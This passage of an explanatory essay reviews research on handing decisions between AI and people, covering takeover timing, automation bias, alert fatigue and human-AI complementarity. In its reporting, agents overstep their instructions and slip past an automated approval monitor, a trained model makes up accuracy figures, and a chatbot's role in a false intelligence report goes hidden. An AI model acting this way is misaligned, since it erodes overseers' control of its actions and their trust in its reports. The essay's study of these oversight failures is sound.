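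In the main test, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave each model the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on cases of that kind. They then estimated the accuracy at which the model would ask for help half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same company. For two others it was above 100%, so they would usually ask even when the answer was certain. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

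The models also misjudged their own accuracy. Without the statement, they behaved as if they were right between 76% and 97% of the time, depending on the model, while their actual average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. They were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on some loan applications and overestimated it by 27 on some decisions about toxic comments.

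Instructions helped some models. GPT-5-mini made the right choice between acting and asking 65% of the time, and 87% when it was told that an error cost four times as much as asking and was given more room to reason. Neither change alone made much difference to a small Qwen model, but together they raised its figure from 62% to 79%. Further training on worked examples of the cost calculation brought the Qwen model to almost 100%, even on a type of task it had not trained on. The trained model had learned to do the calculation but not to estimate how likely it was to be right, so when the researchers removed the statement of accuracy, it made up figures and fell to about 84%.

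Shaikh's *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for an agent that hands cases to a stronger model instead of a person. The extra loss from a bad handover rule depends on how well calibrated the agent is, and the damage is greatest when the agent is confidently wrong. Better calibration therefore matters more than a more sophisticated rule for choosing where to send the case.

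DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the recorded human decision as correct, so their study can't detect cases where asking a person makes the result worse, as it does in the second version of the claims example.

A rule can also use an agent's behaviour instead of its confidence. Xu's prototype uses a second program that calls a person when the agent repeats the same step about three times, takes unusually long, or meets a task that is too complex or risky. The agent succeeded in 84% of its runs with the monitor and 76% without it. But only one of the three handoffs ended in success, so help from people can't explain the monitored agent's 39 fewer failures. These triggers also wouldn't catch an agent that pays the wrong supplier quickly and without repeating steps.

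DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju recommend measuring a model's threshold before giving it real work. A company would need to measure again whenever it changed models. If it replaced an agent that refers payments to a person below 91% with one that does so below 53%, its accountants might welcome the shorter queue without realising that the new agent was making many more doubtful payments on its own.

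## Can a person take over when the machine reaches its limit?

An accountant who receives a doubtful payment from an AI agent can usually review it later, but someone supervising an automated car may have only two seconds to take the wheel. The three views differ first on whether people can take over in the time they have. Those who want a person in charge often rely on people being able to do so, and supporters of the team view think good design can make it possible. A calculated rule can also send cases to people who do worse than expected because they have spent the past hour watching a screen.

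### The time budget

A takeover works only if the warning comes early enough:

warning time ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

The warning time runs from the machine's signal to the harm. The time to act includes the time the action needs to take effect, such as the seconds a car takes to stop. Boeing, for example, allowed four seconds for 737 MAX pilots to respond. The average time to act can mislead. If a car gives five seconds' warning and its drivers need four on average, but one in ten needs seven, about one takeover in ten will fail.

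On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car needed 2.1 seconds of hard braking to stop from 44 miles an hour, and its alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. If a driver took two seconds to notice the woman, understand that she was crossing, decide to brake and press the pedal, the warning would have had to come 4.1 seconds before impact. The alert was 3.9 seconds too late.

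The sensors had detected the pedestrian in time, 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded the record of her movements each time the classification changed. It therefore predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, without alerting the operator, because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded the alert and began to slow the car gently.

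Uber's design assumed that an attentive operator would see the hazard and take over without a warning. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

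The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it criticised Uber for doing too little about a predictable lapse. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars and assigned that person's note-taking to the remaining operator. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

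Some handoffs give a person hours to take over. In an invented example, software sets the dose of a patient's blood thinner, and at 2 a.m. it stops because the latest blood results don't fit its model. The next dose is due at 6 a.m. The doctor on call is dealing with an emergency and sees the message after 45 minutes. She spends 40 minutes reading the notes, waits an hour for a repeat blood test and takes 15 minutes to choose a dose. The pharmacist and nurse then need half an hour to prepare and give it. The whole process takes 3 hours 10 minutes, leaving 50 minutes to spare.

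If the software stops at 4 a.m. instead, the dose will be 70 minutes late. If it hands over three patients at 2 a.m., the doctor can read one patient's notes while she waits for another's blood test, but the third patient's dose will still be late. A handover summary that cut the reading to 15 minutes per patient would get all three doses out on time, as would a second doctor, at much greater expense.

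### When the expert system fails

More time helps only if people can use it to work out what is happening, which is harder after watching a machine do the work. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of situation awareness and skill in people who watch a machine do a task they used to do.

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how people take over when automation fails. Students performed a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the system failed, poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness the students lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively following the system's work.

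In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, including this one, that compared different degrees of automation. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another increases, but not by how much. As automation increased, routine performance improved (0.51 across 16 experiments), but performance after a breakdown got worse (−0.34 across nine) and so did situation awareness (−0.29 across 11). Five of the nine breakdown experiments found worse performance with more automation.

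The trade-off looked much sharper in the six experiments that compared software that only analyses a situation with software that also chooses the action, where the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since people who no longer choose actions have less reason to keep thinking about the situation. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the correlation justifies more research but can't support a design rule by itself.

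Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who did not find the trade-off among nuclear operators, doubt that data from such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather draw design principles from studies of complex work. Their objection is a good reason not to apply the correlations directly to a control room, but it is weaker for cars, where many of the people who have to take over have no special training.

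### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Car makers often try to keep drivers ready by checking that they are watching the road and holding the wheel. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether this is enough in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a highly reliable but imperfect automated car. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the drivers had to avoid themselves.

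Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers gave some explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had noticed it but had not understood that they needed to act. Within the time budget, the reminders had shortened the time drivers took to notice the obstacle but not the time they took to understand that they had to respond.

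Every driver in the test met an obstacle that the car could not handle, so the 28% is not a crash rate for real roads. A driver might also reasonably choose to run over a rubbish bag, so the bag is a weaker test than the car as an obstacle. The experiment is still good evidence that gaze and grip don't prove a driver is ready. *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a set of slides by co-author Ljung Aust (2020), compares how much the drivers who crashed and those who didn't had trusted the car, which is closer to what a designer needs to know.

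Newer research has not overturned this result. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* used a simulator to compare manual driving with a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches. The time when drivers first looked at a pedestrian differed clearly in only one situation, and the researchers warned that this difference could be due to chance. But with the automation on, drivers made their first manoeuvre significantly later and left less time before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed.

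The evidence on what drivers do while the automation is working is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found many more glances away from the road and others didn't, and that findings on workload were also mixed. Drivers may therefore differ a lot in how far they disengage, which is another reason to plan for the slowest takeovers instead of the average.

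### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The crews had more time to think than the driver in Tempe, and they were watching their screens.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first case. A Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when a British Tornado returning to its base appeared on their system as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at them. The crew sent an electronic query to identify it and got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the aircraft's transponder. They had about a minute to decide and fired on the aircraft.

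The crew had little chance of discovering the mistake in that minute. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not only Iraq's. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider view of who was flying where. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have seemed reckless to people who believed a missile was coming. The American investigation found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service (2004).

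The second case shows how a safeguard can fail when people misunderstand the machine's settings. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the account of the psychologist who led the Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant afterwards. Commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The missile hit a US Navy F-18. The officer either had not known the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten under pressure.

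The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. As with sepsis, even a very accurate system will raise many false alarms when real threats are this rare. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its targets would have been friendly aircraft.

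The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since at least eight of the nine engagements worked. To address the shootdowns, it recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is more pessimistic because people are poor at the supervision this requires. He quotes the general who asked for the inquiry as describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in later tests when events did not go as scripted.

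### Do skills fade?

The Patriot crews offer some support for Bainbridge's argument about fading skills, though automation was not the only cause. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had atrophied. The Army was no longer teaching those skills enough, which is easier to fix than skill loss caused by using the machine itself.

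Medicine offers more direct evidence. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, and afterwards they used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in examinations without AI before and after its introduction. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that 19 doctors took part, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 procedures.

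Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). When they worked without it afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so the true change could be small or very large. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

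Because the study was observational, it can't establish that the AI caused the fall. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have got used to searching less actively rather than lost skill. The change appeared within months in very experienced doctors who were still doing some examinations unaided, which seems fast for deskilling. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk suspected overreliance on the AI. A lost habit may return quickly, without the retraining that a lost skill needs.

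There is contrary evidence from a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. The Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to measure how doctors perform without AI, but it is too weak to justify withdrawing a tool that helps doctors find adenomas.

### What helps, and how much

Leaving the person something to decide is the remedy with the most experimental support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), pilots who controlled weapon release while a computer found and identified targets responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation. But the benefit is not reliable. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation to keep operators involved,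 and Onnasch and colleagues found almost no relation in its data between the degree of automation and performance after a failure. Holding the wheel also doesn't keep a driver involved if the car makes all the decisions, as shown by the drivers who hit the obstacle.

There is less evidence that practice helps. Hawley warns that simulators rarely reproduce the extreme situations in which people have to take over, and that crews who rehearse fixed drills become as inflexible as the software. Training should probably include cases in which the machine gives a wrong answer with high confidence and trainees aren't warned. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they continued to perform unaided examinations, which suggests that occasional ordinary practice may not be enough.

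An earlier warning would help, but a machine can warn only of limits it detects. Uber's software had no basis for an alert while it predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's path. Designers can make a system warn at the first sign of uncertainty, but this causes more false alarms, which Uber was trying to avoid. Software that detects a danger early may also be able to respond without the person. When Uber reran the Tempe crash in simulation with software from six months later, the system identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time by itself.

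A machine that can enter a safe fallback state without help does not need a person to take over within the time budget. The Volvo's own emergency braking could have provided such a fallback in Tempe, but Uber had switched it off because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a test-track reconstruction with a dummy, a standard Volvo also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

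This is the best remedy for fast takeovers when a safe state exists. The blood-thinner software might continue the last dose for a few hours if a doctor had approved that in advance. But an airliner can't stop in mid-air, and a Patriot crew that holds fire against a real missile may die. When there is no safe state and only seconds to act, a person who has been watching for hours is not a dependable safeguard. When there are hours to act, a person can be a good safeguard if the hospital provides enough staff and a clear account of the case.

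After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars and added a camera system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds. These measures would probably catch a driver watching television, but they would help less with one who is looking at the obstacle and expects the car to avoid it. For this reason, Victor and colleagues want designers either not to rely on the driver or to make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge.

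Better experiments could show which of these remedies work for professionals. Researchers would need to follow trained operators for months in realistic simulators, with rare, unannounced failures and a comparison group doing the job by hand. They should vary one remedy at a time and report the slowest takeovers as well as the average. To study skill loss, they could randomly assign hospitals to use AI or not, then test all the doctors without AI at intervals for a year or more.

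Such trials are expensive, partly because each participant can be surprised only once or twice. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 130 people in each group to detect a remedy that cut failed takeovers from 28% to 14%. Recruiting that many car drivers is feasible, but it is much harder with Patriot crews or air traffic controllers because there are far fewer of them. Designers in those fields will probably have to combine smaller experiments with careful records of real takeovers.

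## Do people notice when the machine's advice is wrong?

A wrong recommendation usually looks just like a right one, so people get no signal that something has changed, unlike a pilot whose autopilot disconnects. All three views of handoffs depend to some extent on people noticing when a recommendation is wrong.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias covers two kinds of mistakes. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, such as when a doctor gives antibiotics because of a false sepsis alert, although the patient's chart points to something else. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as when a doctor overlooks a feverish patient because no alert came.

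Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment that she and two colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

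Students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it didn't flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed them 65% of the time, though the correct readings were on the same screen, and only one student rejected all six.

These students didn't think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. The aid raised their total score from about 84 correct responses to 89 because most of its prompts were right. Based on these averages, it would have stopped helping if it had failed on about one event in five instead of one in eight, assuming the students behaved the same way.

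Professionals make the same mistakes. Aviation Today reports that in a related simulator test, nearly all the airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

### Why errors get through

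People learn how far to trust a machine from its record. A radiologist who has seen 200 good suggestions has reason to expect that the next will be good too, and Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, built this kind of trust into an experiment. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

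| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the same people would have done without advice. The inexperienced readers might have got some of those 12 scans wrong anyway. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than a hospital should accept. A more accurate product would mislead people less often, but they might find each error harder to catch because they would expect it less.

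It is uncertain how well experience protects people from wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as normal, down from 63% without AI. The most experienced readers rated 63% as normal both with and without AI. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune, and the experts in Dratsch's study were not immune.

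Checking also takes effort, and a machine's answer makes it easy to skip. An eye-tracking study of mammography, covered in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, found that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the abnormality. They looked at suspicious areas less often and for less time. Skitka and her colleagues also suggest two social reasons: people put in less effort when they share a job, even with a computer, and they tend to treat the computer as an authority.

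Some people judge the case correctly and still act on the wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong estimates of breast cancer risk from a language model. They changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. A hospital that tested only how they read the scans would have missed these errors.

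### Advice from language models

A language model can turn many documents into one fluent answer, which leaves the reader with little to check it against. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a tool, such as a calculator, for one step of one's own reasoning.

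Researchers ran three experiments with puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. A well-known puzzle of this type asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts if five machines make five parts in five minutes. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the right answer is five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others.

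In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, though they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. People with the chatbot had an average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone.

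The 80% figure overstates the harm. People often give the same wrong answers unaided, and those who asked for help may have been stuck. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure, because the puzzles that came with wrong advice were chosen at random.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them at once whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they had consulted, up from 20% without pay or feedback. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and few jobs provide feedback so quickly. A loan officer who refuses a good customer on an AI's advice may never learn of the mistake. Time pressure had the opposite effect. Across the experiments, people with 30 seconds per puzzle replaced the chatbot's wrong answer with the right one only 6% of the time.

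AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their chatbot almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a later experiment, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

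Small payments for right answers and equal penalties for wrong ones made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately. But even with money at stake, people who were automatically shown the advice declined to answer only 7% of questions, while people without AI declined 39%.

This effect is easy to find in film trivia, since people may reasonably assume that a chatbot knows more about films than they do. The result is still worrying for handoffs, because accountants and caseworkers send a case back for more information by saying "I don't know", and people who stop saying it are a weaker check.

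### Too many alerts

People can also ignore advice that is right, especially after false alarms. The best-known example is a sepsis prediction model from Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis.

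At the threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two thirds of the total. Staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they responded every time the score crossed the threshold, they would have to examine 109 to find one who developed it in the next four hours. The model also added little to what doctors were already doing, flagging only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

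A nurse who receives alerts like these has good reason to start dismissing them. Colleagues who still trust the system may be reassured when it doesn't flag other patients, so one model can cause both overload and omission errors. The study showed how poor the alerts were but not how they affected care, because it didn't test how staff responded. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it.

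Epic overhauled the model in 2022, the health news site STAT reported that October. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Those orders were a problem because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A 2024 study of the original model, also from Michigan, showed how much such timing matters. The model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, but 62% of the time when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

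A nurse might take such an alert for an independent second opinion when it partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. Neither Michigan study shows how the revised model will perform on a given hospital's wards, so each hospital has to measure what share of its alerts are true and how many of those come before staff have noticed anything.

### How a false cargo report reached the military

The US military's plan to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 shows how information can disappear over several handoffs. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Keating thought the article left the analyst's exact use of AI unclear, but it gives the main steps.

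An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. To judge the answer, the analyst needed to know whether the manifest named the material, an intercept hinted at it, or no source supported it, but probably could not trace the claim back to its sources.

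The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN story, describes such reports as documents that military officials trust. Readers of the report would normally assume that a trained person had weighed the sources. This second handoff apparently hid the chatbot's role, since officials discovered it only later.

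The report then became the basis for the boarding operation. Anyone who received only the order to board would have known even less than the report's readers and would have had no practical way to question the cargo's identity.

Shortly before the boarding, officials looked at the report more closely, found the error and called the operation off. The human check worked, which counts in favour of having one, but it came very late, and nobody has publicly explained what prompted it.

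The evidence for all this comes from four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and CNN could not establish what the cargo really was. The sources also blamed pressure on analysts to work faster. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer quoted by Keating, said bad analysts had always failed to question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the data's origin.

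Outdated data can be as misleading as a false identification. On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data in the military's targeting system. The role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI command-and-control system, is still unclear. The case supports showing the age of the data beside any recommended target, but it isn't evidence that an AI chose the school or that officers deferred to one.

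### Warnings, explanations and first judgments

The simplest remedy, warning people that the machine can be wrong, does not always work. Skitka's students had that warning, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

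In a later study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Adding a second crew member reduced neither. The EU's rule that two people must confirm a match from remote identification may work better than adding a crew member, because the two people have to confirm it separately.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explaining an AI's advice made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Many designers hope that explanations will instead help people spot mistakes.

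Explanations take time to read and can make a bad answer more convincing. They are probably most useful when they point to something the person can check. For example, an accountant who reads that a payment matches clause 6 of a supplier's contract can open the contract. The accountant would have nothing specific to check if the explanation were only that the payment is "consistent with normal activity".

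Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient. Some had to choose an ingredient before the AI's suggestion appeared, while others had to wait for the suggestion or click to see it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

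Making a judgment before seeing the machine's advice can also protect against omission errors. A radiologist who reads the whole scan before any marks appear has already searched the places that the software leaves unmarked. But the person then has to do the full job every time. The accountant with 300 payments a day would need 75 hours to check each contract for 15 minutes before seeing the agent's proposal. A company could require this check only for the largest payments and a few random ones, which would take three hours for twelve payments a day.

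### Uncertainty and sources

Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each AI output, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. This takes little screen space, but the probabilities have to be calibrated. On the medical questions that Saketos and colleagues used, a confidence display would often have misled readers. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing an AI's confidence helped people trust it at the right times but did not by itself make their decisions more accurate. Even with a calibrated number, a person who learns that the AI is unsure still needs to know something the AI doesn't to make a better decision.

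Source labels address that problem more directly. In the ship case, a line stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that no source document named it would have given the first reader a reason to check. The argument for such labels comes more from incidents like this than from experiments. The labels also require software that keeps each claim attached to its source through every summary and rewrite. A general "AI-assisted" notice is easier to add, but readers will probably stop noticing it if nearly every report carries one.

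### Approving what an agent proposes

AI agents often ask permission before they act, and people usually give it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from checking each step to watching and stepping in when needed, but people do this kind of monitoring poorly over long periods.

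A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if 93% of the requests are sensible, a careful user should approve 93% of them. The important measure is the share of harmful requests that users refuse. If 20 requests in 1,000 are harmful and a user refuses 70, those 70 could include all of the harmful ones or none.

A user who receives many requests, like the accountant with 300 payments, can't check each one carefully. Anthropic responded by building a program that approves routine actions and blocks risky ones. In Anthropic's tests, the program missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The sample is small, but the result suggests companies should still reserve some requests for a person, particularly requests for actions that nobody can undo. With fewer requests, the user could spend more time on each.

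### What would settle the question

The experiments are strong enough evidence that designers shouldn't assume people will notice wrong advice. But they don't show how often people miss errors in ordinary work, because most of them used unusually high error rates, unfamiliar tools or tasks with little at stake.

Surveys won't reliably show whether people notice wrong advice. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, almost all the participants said in surveys that AI had helped them reach their goals or save time. But the surveys, especially their closed questions, were poor at detecting when students had surrendered their judgment, which emerged in focus groups instead.

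Planting known errors in real work would be a better test. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether screeners react. A hospital could randomly assign radiologists to read scans without AI, with AI, or with AI only after a first judgment, and then count both kinds of error. Unlike a failed takeover, wrong advice can come up many times without giving the experiment away. If the AI were wrong on 2% of scans and 20 radiologists each read 50 a day, they would see 2,400 wrong suggestions in 120 working days. The software would have to reveal each planted error as soon as the radiologist had decided, before anyone treated the patient. The same method would work for an agent's permission requests, as long as the software blocked the planted actions.

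## Do people and AI together decide better than either alone?

A radiologist who misses some of the software's mistakes can still improve on its results if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Whether people manage this is the third question that divides the views on handoffs. Those who want a person to make the final decision usually expect the person and software together to do better than the software alone, and so do supporters of the team view. Supporters of a calculated rule expect this only for some cases.

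In most experiments, people with AI do better than people without it, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever is better. Field studies show gains over unaided staff, especially in breast screening, but seldom measure how well the software would have done alone.

### Three comparisons

Researchers can compare a person working with an AI to the person alone, the AI alone, or whichever of the two does better. Only the last comparison tests for complementarity, which means that the two together decide better than either does alone. A hospital that must by law have a doctor decide needs only the comparison with the doctor, but one that is free to choose any arrangement needs to test for complementarity, because without it the doctor or the software alone would make decisions that are at least as good.

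In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs, with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give the results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

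On the birds, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. On the reviews, they were more accurate than people alone but less accurate than the AI alone. In every 100 reviews, people replaced a correct AI answer with a wrong one four more times than they corrected an AI mistake. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points on the reviews and 9 on the birds, so a study that compared the pair only with people working alone would make the reviews look like the better use of AI.

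### What hundreds of experiments show

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments provided 370 comparisons, which the researchers put on a common scale:

*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If it is 10 points on a test, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

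Pairs of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). The gain over people alone may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies in which AI helps people are more likely to be published.

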